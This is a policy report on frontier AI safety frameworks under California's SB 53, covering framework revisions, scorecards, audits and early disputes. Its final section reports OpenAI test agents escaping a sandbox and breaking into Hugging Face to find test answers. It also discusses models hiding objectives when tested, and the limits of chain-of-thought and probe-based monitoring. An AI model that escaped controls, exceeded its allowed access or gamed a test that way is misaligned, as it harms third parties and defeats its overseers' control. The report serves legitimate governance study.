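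The lenient rate is the least stable of the main results. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and reclassified many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate, which counts both categories, fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting whole sections instead of single commitments also lowered the strict rate, to 49%, and the lenient rate, to 20%.

The finding that existing commitments mostly weakened is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how often companies left changes unexplained. Zhu also did not compare AI companies with other industries, and airlines or hospitals may explain changes to their safety rules no better.

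### What companies wrote for the law

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that this document will serve as the company's framework under the law. The Responsible Scaling Policy will remain voluntary and set out what Anthropic considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In the same post, Anthropic argued that SB 53 ensures companies cannot "quietly" abandon their commitments as models become more capable or competition grows.

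The split between Anthropic's voluntary policy and its legal framework limits how far that argument applies to Anthropic itself. Two months later, the company openly removed its unilateral pause commitments from the voluntary policy. Under its own division of the two documents, SB 53 did not require it to justify the change, and breaching the voluntary policy would not breach the legal framework. The law's ban on misleading statements still applies, so Anthropic could not safely claim to follow the voluntary policy if it didn't.

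Splitting the documents can also make a commitment both enforceable and vaguer. In the old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic planned security audits that it expected to include independent checks of its threat models and tests by well-known expert attackers. According to Zhu, the surviving counterpart is a statement in the compliance framework that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. California can enforce that statement, but a court would have much less detail to compare with what Anthropic does.

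Anthropic revised the compliance framework three times between March and July 2026 and listed the changes in a changelog, which SB 53 does not require. In one entry, the company wrote that it had "revised risk tiers" in all four risk categories to match its evolving threat models and assessments, but it did not state whether the tiers became stricter or looser. When Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the website that hosts the framework, so readers could not compare them. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions online either, though doing so would cost them almost nothing.

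OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, while a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. The new document is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. It serves both as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office.

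Parts of the new document are quite concrete. For cyberattacks, OpenAI describes three tiers of ability. A model reaches the highest tier if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Outside experts could at least argue about whether a given model can do that. But OpenAI promises only to tailor its safeguards to the model and its release, without attaching a particular safeguard to any tier.

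OpenAI's one firm commitment about release is that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that reduce the risk sufficiently. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it describes its decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment". It "may solicit and obtain" input from outside experts but does not have to. The Attorney General could prove a breach if OpenAI had released a model that its own staff had recorded as too risky, but could hardly prove one otherwise.

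xAI kept a single document and turned it into a legal one. xAI (2025) had published a voluntary *Risk Management Framework* in August. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) replaced it with a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* that cites the law and quotes its definition of catastrophic risk. The content hardly changed. Zhu traced 43 commitments from the August version and found only nine material changes, five of which were additions.

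Unlike most frameworks, the December version also set numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in xAI's internal biology and chemistry set, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure.

Six months later, xAI (2026) rewrote the framework and removed both numbers from the release conditions. Under the new condition, the company must judge each risk acceptable, with a margin of safety. Zhu counted 24 changes that weakened the framework and 10 that strengthened it, and found no published explanation for the revision. SB 53 requires one, though xAI may have published an explanation that Zhu did not find.

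The June version is more demanding in other respects. xAI added manipulation of people to the risks it assesses and committed to a full risk assessment at least once a year. In December it had claimed only that its security could stop a motivated thief who did not work for a state. It now promises a security goal that also covers state-sponsored attackers. In December, xAI also reported that its models were less capable than a human professional at cyberattacks, and it relied on training them to refuse. By June it acknowledged that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences. This told readers something important about how the company viewed the danger, but xAI also removed the two figures that had limited what it could release.

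Two consecutive sentences in xAI's new text, on how the company weighs remaining risk, are identical to sentences OpenAI had published a month earlier. In one, each company commits to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document has tables of these tiers for most of its categories, while xAI's sections on assessing and accepting risk define none. The wording may come from OpenAI or from a source both companies used. Either way, the match shows how easily a company can reproduce a competitor's wording without the definitions that give it meaning.

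Shared templates could make frameworks look more alike than the companies' practices are. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has released a framework template into the public domain, with example language and blanks for companies to fill in (METR, 2025). METR based the template mainly on the EU Code and warned that it did not necessarily reflect METR's own view of a good framework. A template helps companies that have no framework to build on, but readers learn little about a company's practices from passages it leaves unchanged.

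### Whether legal force made a difference

Six of the twelve revisions that Zhu traced came after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, including five of the eight that came with an account. The strict silent revision rate was 60% before that date and 67% after it. Weakenings fell slightly as a share of changes to existing commitments, from 78% to 72%. Neither figure suggests that the law made revisions much clearer or stopped companies from loosening their frameworks.

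But the comparison is a weak test of the law, partly because it covers so few revisions. Zhu also divided the revisions by date, not by whether SB 53 applied to the document. Anthropic's version 3.0, the largest of the later revisions, is the company's voluntary policy. The later revisions also include Naver's framework, though the law may not cover Naver's models. A better test would compare how the same companies revise their legally required and voluntary documents, but most of the legally required ones are too new to have a long history.

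Microsoft's revision is a small piece of evidence that a legal minimum, while raising the standard for companies below it, can lead a company above it to promise less. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it explained in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 requires a review at least once a year, and the EU Code has a similar rule.

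By contrast, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), released that April, added lower thresholds so that the company starts to assess and reduce some risks earlier. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the revision also raised the security standard for misuse risks, with more protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Zhu found ten changes that strengthened the framework and six that weakened it. DeepMind's account of the revision was one-sided, because it fully announced eight of the strengthening changes but none of the weakening ones.

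These documents don't show how much SB 53 contributed to any of the changes. The EU Code became important in the same period, and several features of the new frameworks, including xAI's section on manipulation, follow the Code rather than SB 53. Companies had also been revising their frameworks before either took effect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025.

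The clearest effect of legal force so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary ones. This fits the prediction that lawyers will keep ambitious promises out of anything a state can enforce. A more generous explanation is that the separation lets a company experiment with its voluntary policy, including with stricter rules, without risking a fine each time an experiment fails. If this explanation is right rather than the first, successful experiments should eventually move from the voluntary policy into the legal framework. Anthropic did change a threshold in its compliance framework in July 2026 to match its voluntary policy, but its changelog doesn't show whether the new threshold is stricter.

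### Precise promises and safe ones

A promise that outsiders can check does not always protect them, as the two limits xAI removed show. MASK is a public test, so a researcher with access to a Grok model could run it to check whether xAI had broken its rule, but a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. The limit on restricted biology and chemistry questions was much tighter, at 1 in 20, but xAI had built that test for internal use, so outsiders could not repeat it. When xAI removed both limits, outsiders lost a way to hold it to account. How much safety the public lost depends on what xAI now does before a release, which the document does not make clear.

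A company's safety practices can also be better than its framework suggests. It might test its models thoroughly but describe this in a single vague sentence because its lawyers advised it to. Stelling and colleagues would give that company a low score, and if the sentence had once been more detailed, Zhu would count a weakening even if the company's practices had not changed. Companies also sometimes do less than they promised. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results.

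The earlier illustrative calculation assumed that frameworks name an adequate safeguard for 50% of the risk from covered models. Document studies can't establish the true figure, because a score of 18% is not a probability and readers can't tell from the text whether a safeguard works. But they suggest that 50% is too high for some risks, especially loss of control, for which most frameworks describe research the company hopes to do rather than a safeguard it will use. Even full compliance would require companies to do little about those risks.

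## Observational studies: whether companies do what they publish

A framework reduces risk only if the company follows it. Several groups have compared AI companies' promises with what is publicly known about their conduct. Most of that information comes from the companies themselves, so the studies are better at detecting when a company hasn't published a document than when it hasn't taken a precaution.

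### The White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments.

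Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, partly so that each company controlled its own score.

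The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate evidence. A company that watches for employees trying to copy model weights would get the point if it described its monitoring in a blog post, but would get a zero if it kept the monitoring secret to avoid helping thieves. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers could not check whether companies' descriptions of their practices were true.

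The 53% therefore measures how well companies documented their compliance, which may differ a lot from how often they complied. The low scores on weight security are especially hard to interpret, since companies have a good reason to keep their security measures secret. A missing safety report is stronger evidence of a broken promise, because the company had promised to publish it.

The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months what they did to meet each commitment, partly so that readers can tell whether the companies changed their behaviour. SB 53 goes some way towards this by requiring large frontier developers to list in their transparency reports the steps they took under their frameworks, but they don't have to identify the steps they would have skipped otherwise.

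Most of the sixteen companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 also failed to meet them in full, according to the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group. This was a strict test, since a company that left one element out of its published framework would fail, as would a company that published nothing.

### Two scorecards

Researchers at Stanford University score the developers of large general-purpose models on 100 indicators of openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power used in training, and how people use their models.

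Scores fell partly because the test became harder. The researchers added indicators on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and raised the standard for several existing ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, gives the average as 41, still 4 points higher than in 2023.

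The 2025 edition of the index appeared in December, just before SB 53 took effect, so it describes the end of the voluntary period. Stanford HAI concludes that a company's openness depended mainly on its own priorities rather than on industry-wide incentives. A legal duty to publish is an industry-wide incentive, and a later edition could show whether it narrows the differences between companies. But much of what the index measures, such as the sources of training data, falls outside SB 53.

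The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the subject of the law. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. It also sent each company 35 questions, and five companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Each graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades but kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

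The table shows the overall grades from this edition and the previous one. The last column covers the domain most relevant to company conduct, because the experts were asked to judge the risk assessments companies had carried out and disregard promises.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
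| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The overall grades also reflect matters that have little to do with whether a company follows its framework. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's questions and for endorsing a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. One of the graders heads Encode, a sponsor of SB 53. A company could follow its framework exactly and still get a poor grade because it opposes regulation or sells to the military.

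### Before and after the law

The two editions of the AI Safety Index came out before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so they allow a rough comparison. Among the five American companies, which are the most likely to be covered by the law, one grade rose, two fell and two stayed the same. Among the three Chinese companies, two grades fell and one stayed the same. If the law had greatly improved the conduct of the companies it covers, the American grades should have done better against the Chinese grades than they did.

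Eight companies are too few to rule out a smaller effect. The Future of Life Institute also changed the test by adding indicators on military use and on how companies respond to major incidents, and one new expert joined the panel. For the first time, xAI did not answer the questions, so the missing answers may explain part of its fall. Six months is also a short time for a company to change how it tests models.

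The companies differed more in what they had published. According to the Future of Life Institute, all five American companies published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published none, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had both promised frameworks in Seoul two years earlier.

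This contrast is what we would expect if legal duties kept companies publishing where voluntary promises had failed. But the five American companies had all published frameworks before SB 53 applied to them, so the law cannot explain why they started. Mistral is subject to the EU AI Act, which lets a company give the AI Office a framework without publishing it in full. The contrast supports only the narrower conclusion that the law may keep companies that already publish from stopping. Testing this would require a covered company that wanted to stop.

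### Who published on time

There appears to be no official or independent count of the developers that met SB 53's deadline. Such a count would require a list of the companies the law covers, which outsiders can't compile with confidence because coverage depends on how much computing power a company used to train its models. Xiong and colleagues found that this is among the facts companies disclose least. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still faced choices about which companies the rules should cover and how detailed frameworks should be.

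At least six large American companies had published some kind of framework by the time the law took effect, though only Anthropic and xAI had written one specifically for SB 53. The law may not cover every company in the table. Microsoft, for example, may not have trained a large enough model.

| Company | Public on 1 January 2026 | Next new or revised document |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 | March 2026 |
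| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, written for SB 53 | June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, voluntary | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, voluntary | April 2026 |
| Meta | Version 1.1 of its framework, voluntary | 2026 |
| Microsoft | First version of its framework, voluntary | February 2026 |

SB 53 doesn't require a new document, so a company whose voluntary framework already covered all ten topics would not have been late. The state has not yet settled whether a brief or vague passage legally "covers" a topic.

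Transparency reports have a separate deadline, the day a company releases a new model. Before the law, xAI was not the only company that failed to publish by release day. When xAI released Grok 4, Fortune (2025) noted that other leading companies had been criticized for publishing their system cards late. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published system cards or safety reports for their main models. No public record appears to show whether every covered release had a report on time. Some reports may also be incomplete. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting a promised assessment of loss-of-control risk when it released its Astra models.

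Redactions are equally hard to count. Nobody seems to have collected and compared the companies' descriptions of what they removed. A company could also remove a passage without marking it, and readers who hadn't seen the original would not notice.

It can even be hard to tell which promises were in force on a given day. Zhu found nine cases in which a company changed a document's text but kept the same web address or version label. Two of these changes were material. Zhu recovered many old versions from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, but could not retrieve three versions known to have existed.

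### What outsiders can and cannot check

Outsiders can catch a company that fails to publish a document, or whose documents contradict each other. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reports that in 2025 the watchdog AI Lab Watch used xAI's own documents to show that the company had broken its new safety policy with a coding model. A company that skips a test and publishes nothing about it is much harder to catch.

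For example, a framework might promise that a security team will attack the company's own defences every three months and that a named executive will read the results before each release. The transparency report might then state that the company "regularly tested its security controls". To check whether the company kept its promise, a reader would need the dates of the tests, the results and a record of who read them, all of which are in the company's files. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its grades have the same problem, because it has to assume that official reports are truthful and often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

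Even detailed technical disclosures can leave this gap. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) examines what companies publish about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. A company can use software to check this text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. The method works only if the model needs to write out its reasoning, writes it in readable language and describes what it is really doing. The software must also detect harmful plans, and do so better than software that sees only the model's actions.

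Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each of these five conditions and looked for these indicators in the documents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026. No company reported all five, but each indicator appeared in at least one company's documents, so reporting all five seems feasible. The companies published some unwelcome findings, including that their newest models were harder to monitor in this way. But the figures came mainly from private tests that outsiders couldn't repeat, and each company measured differently. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the exercise with evaluators who work inside the companies or with an independent verification body.

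Reviewers with inside access have already found gaps in companies' safeguards that the public documents did not show.

### What audits would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public transparency can't give outsiders well-founded trust in AI companies, because many important details are legitimately confidential and experts have to interpret them. A public report also rarely shows exactly how a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. The paper proposes that independent auditors examine models, internal records and computing systems, and interview staff.

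In the example of the quarterly security tests, an auditor could read the test logs, compare their dates with the release date and ask the executive about the results. This would show whether the company had kept its promise, and the weaknesses would not become public. The auditor could also examine models that the company uses only internally.

Audits can differ greatly in depth, so Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels".

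| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | As level 2, but taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
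| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Under the Illinois law, a company can pass an audit by following a weak framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also judge the company against the industry's best practice. They warn that an audit's findings can become misleading within days or weeks as companies adjust their models, so they recommend new checks after major releases and serious incidents, along with continuous automated monitoring. A yearly audit, as in Illinois, may describe a model the company has already replaced.

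For the largest companies, finding qualified, independent auditors is probably harder than paying for them. Suppose an audit takes 20 specialists three months, and each specialist costs $500,000 a year. The audit would cost $2.5 million, which is 0.5% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million and about 0.01% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The staffing and cost figures are invented, and the estimate leaves out the time of the company's own staff. Auditing ten companies a year this way would take 50 specialists working full time, and they would need to understand AI testing, computer security and corporate governance without having financial ties to the companies.

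It is hard to keep an auditor independent when the company chooses and pays it, because an auditor that reports too many failures may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, rules against shopping for a lenient auditor, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Giving auditors access also creates a security risk, since every additional person who sees a company's security plans could leak them. An auditor can reduce this risk by letting only a few team members read the most sensitive files, on the company's premises.

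The argument for audits rests mostly on experience in other industries, such as finance and consumer products. No study has yet shown that audited AI companies have fewer dangerous failures. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that test or certify products and could gain business from a mandate. Even so, an audit shows whether a company took the steps it described, which public documents do not.

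### What behavioural tests cannot verify

An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test it promised without knowing whether the model is safe. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this problem is most serious for claims that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective.

In most safety tests, testers give a model tasks and observe what it does. This can prove that a model has an ability, such as writing working attack code. Good behaviour proves much less, because a model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. More tests of the same kind will not tell them apart. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so the problem is not purely theoretical.

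For each law, Seth and Sankarapu assess an "audit gap" between the access needed to verify its safety claims and the access that outside evaluators routinely get. They rank five levels of access to a model: observing its behaviour, reading documentation, partial access to its internal workings, full access to them, and working inside the developer under state authority. They rate SB 53 red, their worst rating, because they think evaluators can't close the gap with the tools now in wide use. They rate the EU AI Act amber, meaning that better access could close the gap.

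The difference between these ratings depends heavily on the authors' reading of the laws. Their table lists the same kinds of accepted evidence (behavioural tests and documents) for both. SB 53 requires a company to describe its risk assessments and summarise the results, and an auditor can verify both from records. It doesn't require the company to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. The criticism applies more to readers who treat a completed assessment as proof of safety.

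Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine models' internal activity as well. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test for patterns in that activity. In one experiment they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers who ran it had access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators usually don't get.

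Even with this accuracy, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. If 100 of a model's 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probe would catch at least 95 of them but would also flag about 1,000 honest answers, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. An auditor could use the alarms to decide where to look more closely, but not to certify that a model is honest. Seth and Sankarapu accept that methods for reading models' internal workings are not yet mature enough to verify the strongest safety claims. They propose trying these methods in voluntary testing before any law requires them.

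## Case reports: the first disputes and lawsuits

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, there appeared to be no fines or court rulings under the law. The main early cases are a dispute over one clause in OpenAI's framework and a later cyberattack that OpenAI's own AI agents carried out on another company. These cases show who reads the published documents, what those readers can achieve, and when they need powers that publication doesn't give them. There are too few cases to show how often publication makes companies more careful.

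### A model that OpenAI rated "high"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that it was the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model gets this rating if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

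OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the rating as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The model was the first to pass the cut-offs on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one of them, it completed 80% of the attack scenarios in a simulated network, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But when an outside firm, Irregular, tested it on multi-stage attacks, it solved none of the challenges.

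Up to this point, the framework worked as an if-then rule should. Although the results were uncertain, OpenAI applied its safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked frequent users of the riskier abilities to verify their identity.

### Two readings of one clause

The dispute was about the danger from the model itself. A model that is good at hacking could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company while OpenAI's staff use it for their own work, but only if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developer did not intend. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model rated "high" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For models rated "high" in cybersecurity, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment during internal use.

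The wording could mean that every model with that rating needs these safeguards, or that a model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest the first reading. It had meant the second, and it promised to make this clearer in future versions.

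In the same document, OpenAI disclosed two facts that weakened its position. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a public test of how well models complete tasks on a computer. It also monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and acknowledged that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment risks would require. OpenAI had therefore come close to admitting a breach if the first reading was correct, while under the second its compliance depended on an ability that it could not measure well.

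Within days of the release, the watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The group argued that the "high" rating alone triggered the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. If the wording was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

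OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. Internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that judgment.

Several outsiders rejected the claim of ambiguity. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from April 2025, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers the safeguards in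 question, which suggests that critics did not invent their reading for the dispute. But the post's summary is short and may omit a condition, so it does not settle what the clause meant.

OpenAI's best argument comes from the purpose of the clause. A model that loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a long act of sabotage, however well it hacks, so it makes sense to require the safeguards only when a model has both abilities. The critics' best argument is that companies write thresholds in advance so that they don't have to decide which conditions they meant while under pressure to launch.

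### Where the dispute stopped

Outside scrutiny worked up to a point. A small watchdog group compared two public documents, found an apparent contradiction within days and got a national business magazine to report it. OpenAI then had to explain its reading in public. But OpenAI had noticed the ambiguity before its critics wrote about it, since it had already described it in the system card. Perhaps its staff checked the release against the framework more carefully because they expected outsiders to do the same, though they may have been as careful anyway.

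A representative of the California Attorney General told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have become public since. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a company releases a model.

A lawsuit would have been difficult. The state would have had to show that the Preparedness Framework was the framework OpenAI had to follow under SB 53, and that the critics had read the clause correctly. If a judge accepted OpenAI's reading instead, the state would also have had to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. The state could have claimed that OpenAI misled the public, but the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and OpenAI had disclosed its interpretation on the day of the release.

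The state could also have asked whether OpenAI's explanation changed the framework. If the original clause covered every "high" model, then the system card note exempting some of them loosened a commitment, and might not satisfy SB 53's rules on announcing such changes. If the clause always had the meaning OpenAI gave it, the note did not change the framework.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the clearer wording by early December. It was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but by then it was dealing with a much more serious incident.

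The legal status of the clause may have changed even though its text did not. In February, Fortune described the commitments in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding under SB 53. OpenAI then published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties, and in July Fortune called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. If the same dispute arose now, OpenAI could argue that California cannot enforce the document containing the clause.

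Google faced a similar complaint that month. On 12 February it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a public reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings a material increase in performance. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson said the new mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. Seven days after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so people had used that model for seven days before Google published its evaluation. Outsiders could compare test scores and dates, but only Google could confirm which model was running.

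A precise rule might not have prevented these arguments. In 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the MASK test, a week after publishing a framework that set the limit at 50%. Because the limit was a number, outsiders could prove that the model exceeded it, but the company argued that the limit did not apply to coding models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking real targets. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they found a way out to the internet, inferred that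 Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

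The known harm was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data or the availability of its services, presumably referring to its own customers. The agents had, however, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as they left its systems. There are no reports of deaths or injuries.

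The attack revived the argument from February, when OpenAI had argued that the misalignment safeguards did not apply to GPT-5.3-Codex because the model could not work alone for long periods. By July, OpenAI was using and testing models that clearly could. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI described a separate problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

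Outside experts again turned to the published framework. Its "critical" level, the one above "high", applies to a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Several experts thought the models in the July attack had reached this level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, agreed but saw room for dispute, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough.

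OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had reached the "critical" level and instead promised a technical report. In August, eWeek reported that OpenAI was tightening the isolation of its research systems and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. These costly precautions were roughly the kind the framework prescribes, but they followed an attack that had alarmed customers, governments and OpenAI's own staff, any of whom could have pushed the company to act even without a published framework.

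Stricter enforcement in February might have helped prevent the attack. The disputed clause called for protection against misbehaving models inside the company, and that protection failed in July. If the state had forced OpenAI to monitor every "high" model as it worked, staff might have noticed the agents sooner. But the clause concerned large-scale internal use, and OpenAI might have argued that a test of an experimental model fell outside it.

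### Why SB 53 did not require a report

This behaviour closely matches two parts of the law's definition of catastrophic risk: a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's control. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also classifies a model "evading the controls of a model developer" as a loss-of-control risk. However, the attack did not involve harm on the scale the law requires, and most of the duty to report depends on harm that has already happened.

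| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The attack on Hugging Face | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury | No reported deaths or injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | An attack without human direction, but with no casualties and no sign of damage near $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported deaths or injuries | No |
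| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got round OpenAI's controls during a test of their hacking ability | Arguable |

The state concluded that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to KQED, this was because the law covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm, and because it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

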